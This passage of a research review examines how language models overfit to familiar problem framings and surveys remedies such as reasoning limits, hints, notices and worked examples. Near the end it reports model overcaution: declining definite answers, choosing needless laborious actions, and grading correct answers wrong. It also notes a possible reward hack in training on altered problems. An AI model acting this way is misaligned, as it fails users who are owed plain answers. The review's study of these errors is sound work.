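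Evidence from more realistic tasks is still limited. Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* that training models on medical material improved their exam results but not their performance on a set of authentic clinical problems, where even leading models had significant gaps. This is a good reason not to treat exam scores as a measure of clinical ability. The finding doesn't show that framing caused the gaps, since real cases are also longer, messier and less complete than exam questions.

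Of the four assumptions, the one behind leading questions may matter most outside exams, because worried people often ask whether a symptom is a sign of a particular disease, and doctors may ask a model to confirm a diagnosis they already have in mind. Researchers could test this with the records of patients whose first diagnosis was wrong and of similar patients whose first diagnosis was right. They would give a model the notes available at the time of that diagnosis, without a list of options, and ask either "What is the diagnosis?" or "Is this X?", where X was the first diagnosis. If the model caught fewer of the wrong diagnoses with the second wording, the form of the question would be influencing its clinical judgement.

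## What reduces the error

A remedy for framing overfitting can also show what causes it. If a model stops giving the Fibonacci answer when someone cuts its reasoning short, the later part of its reasoning probably contributed to the error. If it stops when someone states a missing fact, it could use the fact but hadn't thought of it. But a change that made the model suspicious of every question would also raise its score on altered problems, so a useful test includes ordinary problems to check whether the remedy makes the model worse at them.

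### Stopping the reasoning early

In 2025, Jang and colleagues tried the most direct remedy, limiting how long the model reasons, on Qwen3-32B. When the model reached a token limit, they inserted a sentence in its own voice saying that time was limited and it had to answer now. The low, medium and high limits were 2,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens for AIME problems, and 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 for MATH500. They also tested three hints with no limit on reasoning. The table gives plain accuracy.

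| Qwen3-32B, accuracy (%) | Altered AIME | Original AIME | Altered MATH500 | Original MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 29.6 | 72.8 | 30.6 | 85.5 |
| Low limit | 51.5 | 28.7 | 42.0 | 68.0 |
| Medium limit | 39.7 | 50.0 | 36.0 | 76.5 |
| High limit | 36.0 | 57.4 | 34.0 | 81.0 |
| Hint 1 | 42.7 | 75.7 | 40.5 | 85.5 |
| Hint 2 | 37.5 | 73.5 | 37.0 | 85.0 |
| Hint 3 | 36.0 | 69.9 | 32.0 | 87.0 |

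The low limit had a similar effect on p-pass@1, which counts only the runs in which the model recognized the changed condition. On AIME, p-pass@1 rose from 33.3% to 53.7% for the altered problems and fell from 75.4% to 31.1% for the originals.

On both altered sets, accuracy fell each time the limit increased. This is good evidence that the later reasoning made answers worse, at least in this model. It fits the earlier finding that Qwen3-32B did better on these problems with its reasoning mode off.

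The loss on the originals probably has a different cause. Many of the alterations make a problem much shorter to solve (the two runners race once instead of six times, for example), so 2,000 tokens may be plenty. An original AIME problem can take far more, and a model that has to stop halfway often has to guess. The limit keeps the model from drifting back to the familiar solution on altered problems, but it can also keep the model from finishing that solution on the originals, where it is correct.

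A shorter budget is therefore no general cure, because someone has to set it before knowing which kind of problem will come up. Suppose that a share *a* of the problems are altered. The low limit changes overall accuracy on AIME by

21.9 × a − 44.1 × (1 − a) percentage points

which is positive only if *a* is above 67%. For MATH500, the break-even point is about 61%, and with the medium and high limits it ranges from 57% to 71%. In ordinary use, nearly every problem that looks like an AIME problem is one, so any of these limits would do more harm than good.

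Asking for less reasoning doesn't always help on altered problems. o4-mini solved 19.1% of the altered AIME problems at its low reasoning setting, 25.0% at medium and 22.8% at high. It also did worst at low on altered MATH500. Jang and colleagues take this as proof that most of their altered problems need complex reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with Qwen3-32B's results. At its low setting, o4-mini may reason too briefly to solve even a simplified problem. Making a model plan a short answer is also different from cutting off a long one.

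### Hints and notices

Jang and colleagues wrote the three hints in the table for Qwen3-32B, one for each pattern they had found in the traces. In the hints, they told the model that the problem contained no typing errors and that it had to follow the instructions. They conclude that the model kept relying on familiar reasoning and that some hints harmed performance on the original problems.

All three hints raised accuracy on both the altered AIME and altered MATH500 problems, and the largest loss on the originals was 3 points. The first hint raised accuracy by 13 points on altered AIME and 10 on altered MATH500, with no loss on the originals. With this hint, the model's accuracy on altered AIME came close to the 43.4% it scored with reasoning mode off, and it could still reason at length when a problem required it.

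The evidence is still limited. Jang and colleagues tested the hints on one model, with four answers per question, and the AIME scores have an uncertainty of about 6 to 8 points. Even with the best hint, the model got fewer than half of the altered problems right, although faults in the answer key may partly explain this. In their introduction, Jang and colleagues also promise an algorithm that restates the problem automatically, but they don't report results for any such algorithm.

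In April 2025, Yan and colleagues tested many more models with the notice mentioned earlier, which said the problems were correct and should be taken literally. Across all the models, the notice raised accuracy on the altered text problems by about 5 points and lowered it on the originals by about 3.

Models varied widely around those averages. o1 gained 11 points on the altered problems and lost nothing on the originals. Gemini 2.0 Pro also gained 11 points, but its accuracy on the originals fell from 81.9% to 44.4%. When Yan and colleagues read the responses, they found that models had often become too strict about wording. When asked whether a game was fair, for example, a model would question the definition of "fairness" and decline to give a definite answer. On the image problems, GPT-4.5 gained 23 points on the altered versions and lost 14 on the originals.

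In their "cautioned" prompts, Gema and colleagues told the model that it didn't have to use its whole reasoning budget, but Claude Opus 4 still lost accuracy. The prompts didn't mention tricks or misleading wording, so the results don't show whether warning a model about those would help.

### Worked examples

A prompt can show the model examples instead of describing the problem. Yan and colleagues tried placing the original problem and its solution before the altered version. Separately, they tried giving the model a set of different altered problems with their solutions.

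| Accuracy on altered text problems (%) | No example | Original shown | Original shown, with notice | Five other altered problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 29.9 | 38.2 | 49.4 | 43.9 |
| GPT-4.5 | 26.6 | 32.7 | 41.3 | 38.5 |
| GPT-4o | 21.3 | 23.8 | 31.4 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.7 | 28.4 | 29.0 | 27.8 |

Showing the original problem alongside the altered one helped all nine models in this comparison, by about 5 points on average, though it could easily have hurt them by putting the familiar solution in front of them. Seeing both versions may make the change easier to notice, which would mean that part of the error comes from overlooking it. But overlooking the change can't be the whole cause, since even o1, given both the original and the notice, got only about half of the altered problems right, compared with 86% of the originals.

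These scores cover only altered problems, so they don't show whether the five altered examples hurt accuracy on ordinary problems. The examples might teach a model to read more carefully, or they might teach it to assume that every problem has been altered. That assumption would raise its score on altered problems and lower it on ordinary ones.

The same doubt applies to the problems with no solution. When the prompt included the notice and another unsolvable problem as an example, GPT-4.5's accuracy rose from 13.1% to 58.1% and o1's from 13.8% to 41.3%, while R1 reached only 11.3%. But a model that replied "no solution" to every problem would score 100%, and Yan and colleagues didn't report comparable results for solvable problems preceded by the same example.

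The notice alone raised scores on the unsolvable problems by about 11 points. This is odd, because a guarantee that the problem is correct would normally imply that it has a solution. The request to take the wording literally probably caused the improvement.

Gema and colleagues found that examples helped more clearly on a different kind of task. They asked models to predict the grades of 500 students, on a scale from 0 to 10, from facts such as study hours, sleep and stress level. Study hours had the strongest correlation with real grades, at 0.73. Without examples, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to study hours and more to sleep and stress as it reasoned longer. With 8 or 16 examples of other students and their grades, every model's predictions became more accurate, and Opus 4 continued to rely mainly on study hours.

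This shows that examples can keep long reasoning tied to the evidence when the model would otherwise have to guess which facts matter. The models often found the most similar student among the examples and started from that student's grade. The birthday question already contains everything needed to answer it, so an example from another puzzle could only show the model how to approach it. Yan and colleagues' results suggest that this helps much less.

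### Stating the condition or asking the model to find it

The decisive fact is missing from the car-wash prompt, so an obvious remedy is to add it. Li and colleagues did this in CORE-100. For example, they added a clause to a prompt about moving a couch, stating that the couch is far too heavy to carry.

Stating the condition raised accuracy by 16 points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B, compared with adding an irrelevant clause. The other seven models gained 7 points or less, mostly because they had less room to improve. These models can evidently use the condition when it is stated, so many of their errors came from failing to identify it on their own.

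Stating the condition in the prompt doesn't help with the infertile rabbits, because that prompt already says they are infertile. It also requires the user to know the condition in advance, and a user who knows that the car has to be at the car wash has little need for the model's advice.

Instructing the model to look for the condition itself would be more practical. Li and colleagues tested four such instructions on four models. They measured *selectivity*, how often a model chooses the laborious action when a condition requires it minus how often it does so when nothing requires it. A model that always drives to the car wash, whatever the errand, has a selectivity of zero.

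| Change in selectivity (points) | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | +0.9 | +0.1 | −1.3 | +0.4 |
| List the necessary conditions | −1.9 | −4.4 | +2.7 | −1.0 |
| Break the goal into steps | −5.6 | −1.4 | +1.0 | +4.1 |
| Imagine the key resource is missing | −7.0 | +0.9 | +2.6 | −31.1 |

The first three rows contain the twelve comparisons Li and colleagues planned in advance. Only one, the 4.1-point gain for R1, was still statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Six of the twelve changes were negative.

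The instructions may still bring hidden conditions to mind, but even without them, Opus 4.6 chose correctly almost every time a condition applied, and R1 did so 96% of the time. Their remaining errors were mostly on prompts where nothing required the laborious action, and searching for more conditions is unlikely to fix those. The instructions might help a weaker model like Llama 4 Scout more, but Li and colleagues didn't test that in this experiment.

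They did test the listing instruction on Llama 4 Scout with their earlier, less tightly matched set of 500 prompts. The model's accuracy, counting a prompt as correct only if all ten answers were right, rose from 51.2% to 57.8%. The gain came from prompts without a hidden condition, where accuracy rose from 28.4% to 58.2%. On prompts with the condition, it fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds of prompt in that set, but the gain didn't carry over to CORE-100.

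More elaborate instructions about how to reason can also fail. *Less Is More* (Cázares, 2026) tested them in April 2026 on GPT-OSS-120B, which had to decide whether one algebraic equation always implies another. For example, x ⋆ y = y ⋆ x doesn't imply that x ⋆ (y ⋆ z) = (x ⋆ y) ⋆ z. One counterexample is enough to show this. If ⋆ picks the winner in rock-paper-scissors, the first equation always holds but the second can fail.

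The model solved 68% of 50 problems with no added instructions, and 70%, 62%, 60% and 58% with four different reasoning frameworks in the prompt. Cázares writes that all four lowered accuracy, but the first raised it by one problem. The largest drop was five problems, or 10 points, which is within the baseline's margin of error of about 13 points. On the full set of 400 problems, the baseline was 59.75%, so the frameworks may have made little difference.

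According to Cázares, the model failed by writing plausible arguments that met the framework's criteria, then answering "true" even when a small counterexample existed. This resembles framing overfitting, except that the form came from the instructions rather than from a famous problem. A remedy also needs testing on more than one set of problems. Another of Cázares's prompts scored 79.25% on the 400 problems but 55.5% on the competition's official benchmark, slightly below the 56.3% scored with no added instructions.

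### When a model expects a trick

A model that looks harder for hidden conditions may start to find them in ordinary questions that have none. Li and colleagues measured a form of this overcorrection on CORE-100 by counting how often models chose the laborious action when it was unnecessary. Even without special instructions, the ten models did this 12% to 39% of the time. People did it about 10% of the time, though this figure is probably too low because Li and colleagues used the same people's answers to select the questions.

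Some instructions made the problem worse. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions raised its rate of unnecessary caution by about 5 points, and asking R1 to imagine that the key resource was missing raised its rate by 31 points. Both models' accuracy barely changed on questions where a condition did apply, so a test made up only of such questions, like the car wash one, would not have shown either effect.

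Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers to CORE-100 questions. When the grading notes contained only the question, the correct answer and the response, it graded all 480 correctly. In a second round, the notes also named the hidden condition, even for versions of the questions that no longer had it. GPT-5.4 then marked 95 of 96 correct answers to those versions as wrong. Grading isn't the same as answering, and the notes were misleading, but the result shows how strongly a model can apply a condition just because someone has mentioned it.

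None of these experiments used a plain warning that a question might be a trick. The nearest equivalents are Jang and colleagues' hints, which reduced performance on ordinary problems only slightly, and Yan and colleagues' notice, which greatly reduced some models' performance. It is therefore unclear how a general warning would affect performance on ordinary questions, or whether newer models would respond to it differently.

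Training a model on altered problems would carry a similar risk. If every rabbit problem in the training set had infertile rabbits, the model could earn its reward by always answering that the population stays the same. The set would also need ordinary rabbit problems, so that the model had to read the condition to answer correctly.
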